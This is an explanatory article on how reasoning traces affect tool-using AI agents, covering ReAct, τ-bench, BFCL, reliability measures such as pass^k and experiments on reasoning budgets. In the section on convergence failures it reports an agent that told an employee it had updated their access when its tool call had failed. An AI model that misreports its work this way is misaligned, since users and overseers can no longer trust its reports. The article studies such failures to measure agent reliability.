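# Chain-of-thought reasoning and the reliability of tool-using AI agents

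## How tool-using agents work and where the reasoning goes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The model itself only produces text, so to look up a booking or run a program, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and passes the result back. The harness also supplies the prompt and enforces limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

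Developers can have the model write a reasoning trace before each tool call, in which it works out what to do. This is usually called chain-of-thought reasoning, and its large gains on mathematics problems are well documented. Agents are a harder case because their mistakes change things outside the conversation, and because they cannot deduce much of what they need to know and must query a database for it.

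### The loop, on one flight booking

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a small airline with a database, thirteen tools and a written policy. When a customer asks to move to a later flight, the agent can read the booking with `get_reservation_details` and change it with `update_reservation_flights`. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the update tool does not check for this, so the rule holds only if the agent applies it.

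The model starts with a context containing the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. Once it has the reservation number, it writes a call to `get_reservation_details`. The harness runs the call and appends the record to the context, including the passengers, flights, payments, time of booking and, in one field among many, the cabin class. The harness then sends the whole context back to the model, which writes the next action. This context is the model's only memory between steps. The cycle repeats until the model gives its final answer, the customer ends the conversation or the harness reaches its limit (30 agent actions in the original τ-bench experiments). One complete attempt is a run, and its full sequence of reasoning, calls and results is the run's trajectory.

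Without a reasoning trace, the model writes an action immediately after the record arrives. The first few words of its output determine whether it changes the booking or writes to the customer, so the computation that produces those words has to connect the cabin field to a rule several pages further up. If the model gets this wrong and calls `update_reservation_flights`, the tool call succeeds and changes the database, so the run fails without producing an error message.

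With a reasoning trace, the model might first write that the cabin is basic economy, that the policy rules out a flight change, and that the tool will not catch the mistake. It might go on to note that the customer can still cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if travel insurance covers the reason. Its next action would then be a message that declines the change and, where one of those conditions holds, offers to cancel and rebook. (Nothing guarantees this. A model can talk itself into the wrong call, and it can also make the right one in silence.)

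*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, formalizes the difference. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t$, made up of every observation and action so far, and picks its next action $a_t$ from a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Ordinarily the actions come from a set $A$ of things that affect the environment. ReAct enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language, whose elements are called thoughts. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, which becomes $(c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. So a thought can help or harm later actions only by being in the context when the model picks them.

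### Four ways of getting a model to reason

The oldest of these is chain-of-thought prompting, which uses instructions or examples to get a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers had already trained models on written-out solutions, but good ones are expensive to collect in bulk. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got the same behaviour without further training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A bare instruction, "Let's think step by step", also worked. One of Wei, Wang and colleagues' example prompts was already close to an agent's task. In it, a user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit, and the model explains that an energy bar will do before listing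 the robot's moves. In a present-day agent, the equivalent is a line in the prompt that asks the model to explain each tool call before making it. The explanation appears as ordinary text that the developer can read.

ReAct prompts a model to produce thoughts and actions, and the environment supplies an observation after each action. The prompts contained between one and six handwritten example trajectories. For questions that the model could research on Wikipedia, a thought came before every action. For longer tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household, the model chose when to insert one. The implementation was crude, as shown by a household prompt reproduced in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024). In that prompt, a thought is an action that starts with the word "think", and the environment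 returns "OK". ReAct did better than the same prompts with the thoughts removed, and that comparison is still the basic experiment in this field.

A reasoning model needs no such prompt, because its developers have trained it to produce a trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which solved 74% of the problems on a hard school mathematics exam in single attempts, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training for its first model, R1-Zero, rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags to set the reasoning apart, but not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model often went back and checked its work, which nobody had explicitly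 taught it to do. The reward came from mathematics, code and logic problems, so it is unclear how much of this skill carries over to tasks such as booking flights. Developers have since started to train on agent tasks directly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), for example, describes models built for work that runs across hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps.

Built-in reasoning traces change what developers using commercial models can control. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists reasoning as on by default for all the company's recent models. On several, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot turn it off. They can set the reasoning effort, which governs how often and how deeply the model reasons, but the model may still skip the trace on a simple request. Developers never see the raw trace. The harness receives an encrypted copy, which it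 must send back unchanged with each tool result, along with either an empty field or a summary written by a different model. The summary is therefore not the text that conditioned the next call. Some of these models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, so the older method of prompting for it does not always work.

Even where developers can switch the reasoning trace off, the model without it is an awkward baseline. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 without thinking occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking can skip a call it needs when the request also demands output in JSON, a structured data format. An experiment that compares such a model with reasoning on and off may partly measure how badly the model handles having reasoning switched off.

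The position of reasoning matters as well as its quantity. In Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. With reasoning only at the start, the model plans once, then calls a calculator and a database without reasoning between them. With interleaved reasoning, it writes a new trace after each result. In both versions, the model makes the same two calls and reaches the same answer, $7,500, which is 44% above average. Reasoning between calls can only help when a result contains something the opening plan did not allow for, such as a cabin class.

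The "think" tool handles this case differently. It takes one argument, a string called "thought", and is described to the model as fetching no new information, changing no data and only adding the thought to the log (Willison, 2025, *The "think" tool*). Because the thought is an ordinary tool call, any model that can call tools can use it in the middle of a run. The τ-bench experimenters tried such a function in 2024 without any gain, and Anthropic revived it in March 2025 with better results. At that time, the company's built-in reasoning happened before the model began its response, so the tool let the model pause to reason about the results of its calls. Built-in reasoning now appears between calls too, and a later note on Anthropic's post recommends it over the tool in most cases.

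### Why it could help and why it could hurt

Language models generate text one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. The argument for reasoning before a tool call is that the model's written conclusions become input to the call. If the model has just written "basic economy, so no flight change", it is less likely to make the wrong call, because it doesn't have to work out the restriction while generating the call.

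Wei and colleagues tested why writing out reasoning steps improves accuracy. To check whether the extra tokens help only by allowing more computation, they had the models write a row of dots instead of the steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. To check whether the steps help only by bringing up relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer and again found roughly no gain. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on the harder GSM8K. The improvement seems to depend on having the content of the steps in place before the answer. However, these tests used word problems without tools, and the models had no training in reasoning.

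Agents make some mistakes that a written reasoning step might prevent. In the household tasks, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one. In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs of a GPT-4o agent in an online shop. In about a quarter, the agent made the wrong kind of decision. In one of these, a customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allows only one exchange call per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other. Another 55% failed because of wrong arguments or wrong information, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a long inventory. Reasoning before acting seems an obvious remedy for both kinds of error, but these failures don't show that it works.

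Reasoning can also cause errors through the same mechanism, because false statements enter the context as easily as true ones and nothing marks them as false when the model writes the next call. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when answering directly. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, the effect was tiny or negative even for large models. Many tool calls may resemble these problems more than the multi-step problems in GSM8K.

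Agents can also go wrong by reasoning about something they should look up. A model can write that the customer probably holds a standard economy ticket, then act on that guess without opening the reservation. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues checked failed answers by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of them when the model could only reason, and in none when it could also search. However, the model that could search sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

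The content of the thoughts may have little to do with the benefit. Verma and colleagues changed only the example trajectories in the household prompts. Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example, which should hurt performance by ReAct's logic, raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 43.3%. Replacing them with a stock phrase that carried no information about the task raised it to 36.6%. They conclude that the models were mostly imitating examples that closely resembled the task. That conclusion fits the three OpenAI models they tested better than it fits Claude Opus, which did best of the four with the original prompt but fell from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase. Current reasoning models need no example trajectories, so the result does not transfer directly to them, but it is still a good reason to distrust any comparison in which adding "reasoning" also changed the rest of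 the prompt.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on agents comes from a handful of test suites. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the usual test of single function calls. The model gets a request and some function descriptions, and its score depends on whether it writes the right call with the right arguments. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair by having the agent edit code to resolve real bug reports from open-source projects, which human reviewers have screened. A repair succeeds if the tests that failed before it now pass and those that passed before it still pass, so the agent cannot fix one bug by creating another. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* explains these criteria for similar tasks of its own. GAIA tests general assistance with questions that have short, checkable answers but take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation.

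τ-bench has 115 tasks in its online shop and 50 at its airline. A second language model plays the customer. At the end of the conversation, the grader compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained whatever the customer needed to know. This is quick and objective, though it can miss things: an agent that processes a return without first asking for confirmation breaks the policy and may still pass. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, the customer can call tools as well. In the original, the database and the customer's instructions stay the same each time a task is run, and only the wording that the two models happen to produce varies, which makes it possible to ask whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again.

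## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or sometimes fails on any of them, a problem that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues raise in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Suppose that two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs on the same set of tasks. The first always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each customer brings a different request and gets one attempt, both agents fail about one customer in five, but the remedies differ. Retries don't help the first agent, but its developer can find out which requests it fails on and pass them to a person. The second agent has no such group of requests, but a second attempt will usually work, provided the first did no damage.

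### Success in one run, in any run and in every run

Let $p$ be the probability that an agent succeeds in a single run of a task. Three measures use $p$, each averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark. pass@1 is the average of $p$. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ when the runs are independent. pass^k, which the τ-bench paper introduced, is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed, which is $p^k$ under the same assumption.

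For the first agent above, pass^5 is 0.80, because it always solves the tasks it can solve. For the second, it is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. The order reverses for pass@5, which is still 0.80 for the first agent but above 0.999 for the second.

Nobody observes $p$ directly. An experimenter runs each task $m$ times, counts $c$ successes, and works out what would have happened with only $k$ of those runs, picked at random. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to pick them. Of these, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{m-c}{k}$ contain only failures. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the resulting estimates for one task as

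$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and $k=3$, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Its pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and any three runs therefore include a success. For $k=1$, both formulas reduce to $c/m$, which is 0.8 here.

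Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$, instead of counting combinations, gives an estimate that is too high on average. This plug-in estimate, which here is $0.8^3$, or 0.51, amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one successful run can count two or three times. The error is small here but, as the results below show, it can be several percentage points when $k$ is as large as $m$.

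Bjarnason and colleagues ran software-repair agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for this kind of work, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been $p = 0.344$ on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If it had always solved the same third of the tasks, all three numbers would have been equal. The actual results were between these extremes, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time, many almost never, and others inconsistently. The stronger Devstral-2, run in a different harness, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The gap between its pass@5 and pass^5 was narrower, but still 27 points. A single run per task, which Bjarnason and colleagues describe as standard practice, would have given an estimate of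 pass@1 but not of pass@5 or pass^5.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In software repair, a developer with good tests can generate five patches and keep one that works, so pass@5 is a fair guide to how useful the agent is. An airline can't do this with a live booking, because the customer gets only one attempt and a wrong change takes effect before anyone can compare it with others. pass^k is the better guide for that kind of work, although it measures the probability that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed, not that $k$ different customers in a row all get what they need.

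### Consistency of outcomes, actions and cost

Consistency measures whether repeated runs agree, whatever they agree on. The usual definitions come from Rabanser and colleagues. For outcomes, they start from the variance of a success-or-failure result, $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

$$1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2,$$

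and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of this over tasks. The agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1, since $p$ is either 1 or 0 on each. The agent that solves everything with probability 0.8 scores $0.6^2$, or 0.36.

An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so outcome consistency can be misleading as a measure of improvement. Suppose a reasoning step takes an agent from never solving a certain task to solving it in three runs out of ten. The agent has improved, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.16. A developer who looked only at consistency would remove the reasoning step. Consistency is close to meaningless alone, but alongside pass@1 it helps show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or scattered across many.

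The formula also overstates an agent's consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its measured score averages 0.2 over many sets of five. Two versions of an agent should therefore be compared on the same number of runs.

An agent can take different actions across runs and still reach the same outcome. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation by comparing every pair of runs of the same task in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The second compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Each score is 1 minus the average distance.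 If one run looks up a booking, checks the policy and then changes the booking, and another looks it up, changes it and then checks the policy, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The order, which is what matters to a compliance officer here, scores only 0.33 because it takes two edits to turn one sequence of three actions into the other.

Neither comparison detects much if an "action" is just the name of a tool, because two runs that refund different orders would look the same. A developer can catch this difference by treating the tool name and its arguments together as the action, at least for calls that change records. Free-text arguments are best left out, since two runs will rarely word the description of a support ticket identically.

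Low consistency of actions is not a fault in itself, because many tasks have several good routes to the same result, and a developer may want variety in open-ended creative work. Inconsistent actions matter most when someone has to audit what the agent did or when a rule depends on the order of steps.

Cost consistency measures how much an agent's resource use varies across runs, for whichever resources the developer records, such as money, time or the number of calls. Each resource's coefficient of variation is its standard deviation across runs divided by its mean, and the score is $e$ raised to the power of minus the average coefficient. If a task costs 40 cents on average with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61. An agent can have perfect outcome consistency and still be hard to budget for if it reasons for a few hundred tokens in one run and tens of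 thousands in the next.

### Convergence and how it fails

All these measures require a definition of success. An agent succeeds when it converges, meaning it reaches a correct end state and stops within the allowed number of steps. It can fail to converge in several ways, which leave different evidence.

The easiest failure to detect is running into the step limit, because the harness ends the run and can record why. A second failure is repeating the same call, or nearly the same one, without learning anything new, as the household agent did when it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from an empty sink. A loop usually ends at the step limit, but it is worth counting separately, because a higher limit may let a slow agent finish but would only make a looping agent's run longer and more expensive.

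Stopping early and falsely reporting completion are harder to see, because the run ends normally. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from Thinkingbox, a test environment for business workflows developed largely at Microsoft. In the first, a customer asks about the status of a support ticket. The agent finds it, explains that it concerns a package marked as delivered that never arrived, and ends the conversation after the customer says thanks. Company policy requires the agent to put such a ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, but the agent left it unchanged. In the second, an employee with read-only access to an internal system asks for write access. The agent's attempt to grant it returns an error because the employee already has some access, but the agent tells the employee that it has updated the access. It should have revoked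 the old permission, granted the new one and opened a ticket, but it did none of these.

An agent can also fail when every step looks right. A customer of an insurance company asks to postpone a payment. The company allows customers at this level two postponements in twelve months. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the history, finds two postponements and records that number in a new ticket. Then it grants a third, marks the ticket as solved and tells the customer that there are now three. No tool returned an error and the agent described its actions truthfully, but the database now contains a postponement that the company's rules forbid.

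This is the basic economy ticket again, since the tool did not enforce the rule. What is new is that the agent had already written down the decisive fact before making the wrong call. Contrary to the usual case for written reasoning, having that number in the context did not help. (A ticket description is not a reasoning trace, and the agent had noted the number without comparing it with the limit.)

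### Grading the end state

A grader who reads only the final message would pass the last two of these runs. Checking that the agent made valid tool calls would catch the access error, but the grader would have to look at the records to catch the third payment arrangement.

Li and colleagues took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and counted how many would have looked complete to a less demanding grader. In 84.9% of them the agent had ended the conversation cleanly. In 80.9% it had also made a call of the kind that changes records, and in 67.2% the last tool result contained no error either. The resulting databases often had more than one kind of error. Of the failed runs, 78% left an incorrect value in some field, 43% left something that should not have been there, and 25% lacked something that should have been.

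Thinkingbox is designed to measure reliability over repeated runs. It contains 507 tasks at five fictional organizations, which cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Each run starts from the same records in an isolated session, so nothing carries over between attempts. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and a program grades the final database. The customer holds back some facts until asked, and the policies are about 900 to 3,700 words long. A run fails if any record is wrong, missing or extra, but the order of the tool calls doesn't matter, so the agent can take any valid route or recover from a mistake.

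In 477 of the tasks, the verdict depends only on the final records, so an agent that makes the right change and then tells the customer the opposite still passes. The other 30 tasks also check the final message, for instance to make sure it doesn't reveal confidential information about a hotel, but a language model has to judge it. The exact comparison of records can also fail a run in which the customer got a correct answer. This happened with the customer who asked about the missing package, where the run failed because of a ticket's status. That may seem severe, but the task's policy required the status change, and in a real support department the status may decide whether anyone follows up.

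### One success against twenty

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on every Thinkingbox task 20 times. With 20 runs per task, the estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded. The costs below use token prices from September 2026. The last column gives the total spent on a model, including failed runs, divided by the number of tasks it solved every time.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Cost per successful run | Total cost per task solved in all 20 runs |
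|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | $0.177 | $24.36 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra resemble the two imaginary agents described at the start. GPT-5.4's average is seven points higher, but Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on nearly twice as many tasks. About 78% of Astra's successful runs were on tasks that it never failed, compared with 39% of GPT-5.4's. A developer choosing by pass@1 would therefore pick GPT-5.4, even if Astra would be the better choice for someone who needs the same request to work every time. GPT-5.4 still costs slightly less for each task solved in all 20 runs, though, because each attempt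 costs about half as much.

At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 7.5% every time. MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded in only 19 of its 10,140 runs, yet it would score above 0.99 on outcome consistency, because repeated failure also counts as consistent.

The paper's headline pass^20 figures are higher for some models than the counts in the table imply. The figure for GPT-5.4 is 30.6%, but it solved only 25.2% of tasks every time. The difference comes from the plug-in estimate, under which a task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.36 to the total instead of nothing. Li and colleagues chose this estimate because the stricter one can't distinguish between models that both fall just short of solving a task every time. Published pass^k figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same estimator.

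Some of the gap may also come from the test environment. The wording of the simulated customer's replies varies between runs, and the customer sometimes makes things up. In an audit of 19,390 customer messages, two language models acting as judges flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Li and colleagues also count technical errors as failures, and 636 of the runs by OpenAI's o3-pro ended in one. If such problems spoiled just 2% of runs at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 67%. Two models still scored more than 45% under the same conditions, so such noise probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 scored 25%, but it does limit what any agent could score.

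Thinkingbox compares models, not reasoning settings. All the agents ran at medium reasoning effort except Mistral-Large-3, which ran with reasoning disabled and succeeded in 4.7% of its runs. That low score is not evidence that reasoning helps, because the experiment did not include runs of the same model with reasoning enabled.

The gap between occasional and repeated success was much smaller when Li and colleagues gave some of the same models short programming problems that involved one request and no customer. GPT-5.4 solved 97% of these at least once in five attempts and 88% in all five. The two tests used different numbers of attempts, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, eight models that ranged from 19% to 67% on the business workflows all scored between 90% and 96% on the programming problems, which suggests that testing single responses can miss most of the difference in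 reliability between agents.

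## Reasoning before a single tool call

A model can get a tool call wrong by picking the wrong tool, or by picking the right one and filling in the wrong arguments. The most direct way to test whether reasoning prevents these mistakes is to grade a single call, apart from the rest of the run. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes a category for this called Multiple, in which each task gives the model a request and two to four functions, one of which fits. A program compares the model's call with a list of acceptable answers. The paper found that the leading models already excelled at single calls, so smaller models have more room to show a gain from reasoning.

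### How much reasoning to allow

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) varied the length of the reasoning directly. The main experiment used 200 Multiple tasks and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. With a token budget of zero, Qi prompted the model to respond immediately with a call in JSON. With a larger budget, Qi prompted it to think step by step within that many tokens. The software cut off the reasoning at the limit, even mid-sentence, and added a line introducing the function call. The model then wrote the call. It always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so sampling added no randomness. Qi then repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-7B and with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

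| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

Of these budgets, 32 tokens, or about a sentence, was the best for all three models. Accuracy fell steadily at larger budgets. At 512 tokens, both Qwen models scored far lower than they did without reasoning, but Phi-3 still scored nearly twice as high.

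The best budget may be even shorter than 32 tokens. Qi found the 1.5B model more accurate with 16 tokens than with 32, both in a finer sweep on 100 tasks (69.0% versus 63.0%) and on all 200 tasks (71.5% versus 64.0%). Even with eight tokens, the model scored 68.0% on the 100 tasks, compared with 41.0% with none.

Eight tokens is hardly enough to reason in. One of the model's traces starts "To calculate the area of a triangle with", which takes about eight tokens and only restates the request. Part of the gain may therefore come from the prompt, since the runs with and without reasoning also used different instructions. In another test on 100 tasks, Qi added one line repeating the required JSON format just before the answer, which raised accuracy at 32 tokens from 63% to 75% without adding any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning in the two-stage prompt with a row of dots, as Wei and colleagues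 did with word problems, would show how much the reasoning itself contributes.

### Which errors disappeared

Qi sorted the 1.5B model's failures by type. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of calls to the right function that had the wrong arguments.

| Budget | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No usable JSON | Wrong arguments, given the right function |
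|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 3.0% | 31% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 33% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% | 52% |

Without reasoning, the model called the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of tasks, and 32 tokens of reasoning almost eliminated this error. According to Qi, the model settles on a function in the first few words of its reasoning and then bases the call on them. In the triangle example, the model mentions Heron's formula in its reasoning and then calls the function named after it, `math.triangle_area_heron`.

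Argument errors rose from 19.5% to 32%, mainly because the model chose the right function more often. It did so in 96% of tasks with 32 tokens of reasoning, up from 63.5%, and it can only make an argument error once it has chosen the right function. Among calls to the right function, the share with wrong arguments barely changed, so short reasoning didn't help this model with the arguments.

The 7B model seems to have improved in a different way. Only 16% of its calls went to the wrong function at the start, so choosing the right function more often can explain at most 16 of the 42 points it gained at 32 tokens. Most of the rest must have come from fewer wrong arguments or fewer unusable outputs, which together fell from over 40% of tasks to under 18%. The paper doesn't report these two kinds of error separately for this model. If many of the early failures were malformed JSON, the gain reflects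 problems with the prompt without reasoning more than the value of thinking.

With 32 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model corrected 60 calls that it had got wrong without reasoning, but it also got 20 wrong that had been right. (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports the same pattern over whole tasks, where higher effort often raises overall success but loses some tasks that lower effort solves.) A developer who knew in advance which requests needed reasoning could have reached 74% instead of 64%. To try to predict this, Qi measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the candidate functions before any reasoning. Surprisingly, the model was slightly more certain on the tasks where reasoning helped than on those where it hurt, but the difference could easily be due to chance. No rule based on this measure did better than giving every task 32 tokens.

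### Naming the function first

Short reasoning helped mostly by correcting the choice of function, so Qi tried a template that makes the choice explicit. The reasoning section of the prompt ends with "Function:", so the model writes a function name first. It then lists the key arguments, and after at most 30 tokens it writes the call. The template scored 64.0% with the 1.5B model and 83.0% with the 7B model, almost the same as 32 tokens of free reasoning. Free reasoning with 16 tokens scored higher, at 71.5% and 84.5%.

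With the template, neither model called an invented function in any of the 200 tasks. Qi calls this a structural guarantee, which is too strong, because the template doesn't stop a model from writing a name that isn't on the list. In 0.5% to 1.5% of tasks, the model did so in the first line but then called a listed function. The improvement is also small, because the 1.5B model with free reasoning had invented a function in only five tasks. A harness can guarantee that no invented function runs by checking every name against the list first. Every task has a function that fits, so the results don't cover requests that no tool can satisfy, where requiring a function name could do harm.

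Constrained decoding is the usual way to enforce such a list. In Qi's version, the model first reasoned freely. The software then calculated the probability the model assigned to each candidate name, inserted the most probable one, and let the model write the arguments. After 32 tokens of reasoning, this method scored 62.5% with the 1.5B model, about the same as the template. With the 7B model it scored 63.5%, nearly 20 points below the template. Qi concludes that the template works because it structures the reasoning, and that restricting the output cannot replace that structure.

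That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 7B model scored 82.5% with free reasoning and neither device, so the large drop under constrained decoding needs explaining. With constrained decoding, the model always chose the right function, and all of its failures were in the arguments. Some outputs were malformed, and others broke off and began an imaginary new request. Qi attributes this to the function name being inserted as fixed text instead of generated by the model. This is an odd explanation, because a language model computes the same thing from a piece of text whether it wrote the text or was given it, unless the software splits the text into different tokens. The fault may well lie in this implementation, so the result gives developers who already constrain function names little reason to stop.

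### Why the long traces did so badly

Constrained decoding is more informative about the drop in accuracy at 256 tokens. When the software limited the 1.5B model to the listed function names after 256 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy was 58% instead of 25%, and none of its well-formed calls went to the wrong function. So on many of the tasks where the model had called a wrong or invented function, it apparently still ranked the right one highest among those listed. This seems to conflict with Qi's description of long reasoning as steering the model towards the wrong function.

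A simpler explanation is that the model had finished reasoning but couldn't stop. The two Qwen models used their entire budget on every task, whether it was 32 tokens or 512. Qi takes this as proof that the software never pushed them past a natural stopping point. It could equally mean that they had no way to end their reasoning and filled the remaining space with more text. In one task about weather data, the model chose correctly at 32 tokens, but after 256 it called a nonexistent function named `photosynthesis.process`. This looks more like the start of a different question than a mistake about the weather. Phi-3's results fit this explanation. It ended its own reasoning early in 68% of tasks at the 256-token budget and never fell below its baseline.

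Misplaced formatting instructions probably did not cause the collapse. When Qi repeated the JSON format just before the answer, accuracy at 256 tokens fell further, from 22% to 15%. The collapse happened in small models from 2024 that had no training in when to stop reasoning. Developers who use such models should cap the reasoning at about a sentence.

### Models trained to reason

The collapse disappears in reasoning models, which end their own traces. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on BFCL, including the Multiple category. They switched reasoning off by inserting the marker that ends a trace immediately after the one that opens it.

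| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Average tokens with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5% | 92.0% | 744 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% | 93.0% | 725 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.5% | 90.0% | 750 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.5% | 88.0% | 1,480 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 23.5% | 61.0% | 959 |

Every model did better with these traces, even though they are longer than the longest budget in Qi's experiment. The three Qwen3 models give the fairest comparison because they have modes with and without reasoning. They gained a modest 2.5 to 5.5 points, or 5 to 11 tasks out of 200. The two models at the bottom have no mode without reasoning, so their scores without it are a poor baseline.

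The benefit also depends on the kind of call. When only one function was available and the model just needed to fill in its arguments, reasoning lowered the 14B and 32B models' scores by about a point on the benchmark's original requests. It raised their scores by more than six points on user-contributed requests, which tend to be messier. On MetaTool, a separate test that includes picking one suitable tool from a list, reasoning lowered the same two models' scores by 6.4 and 7.5 points. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning mainly helps a model choose the right function.

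Even where long traces do no harm, much of the text may be unnecessary. Song and colleagues interrupted a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, at the end of every sentence and made it answer. If it had stopped at the best point each time, its error rate on BFCL would have dropped to 5%, with 89% fewer reasoning tokens. In one example, a user asks for the area and perimeter of a circle of radius 5 and the circumference of a circle of diameter 10. The model reaches a correct set of calls, then continues reasoning about whether "perimeter" was a slip and whether it should make the same call twice, and gives a wrong answer.

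The 5% is a best case, because choosing the stopping point in hindsight gives the model another chance to be right after every sentence. Song and colleagues also built a rule that works without hindsight, ending the reasoning when the model gives stopping almost as high a probability as continuing. On the Multiple category, this rule changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy by at most one point and saved between 3% and 12% of the tokens, which is only a small part of the waste.

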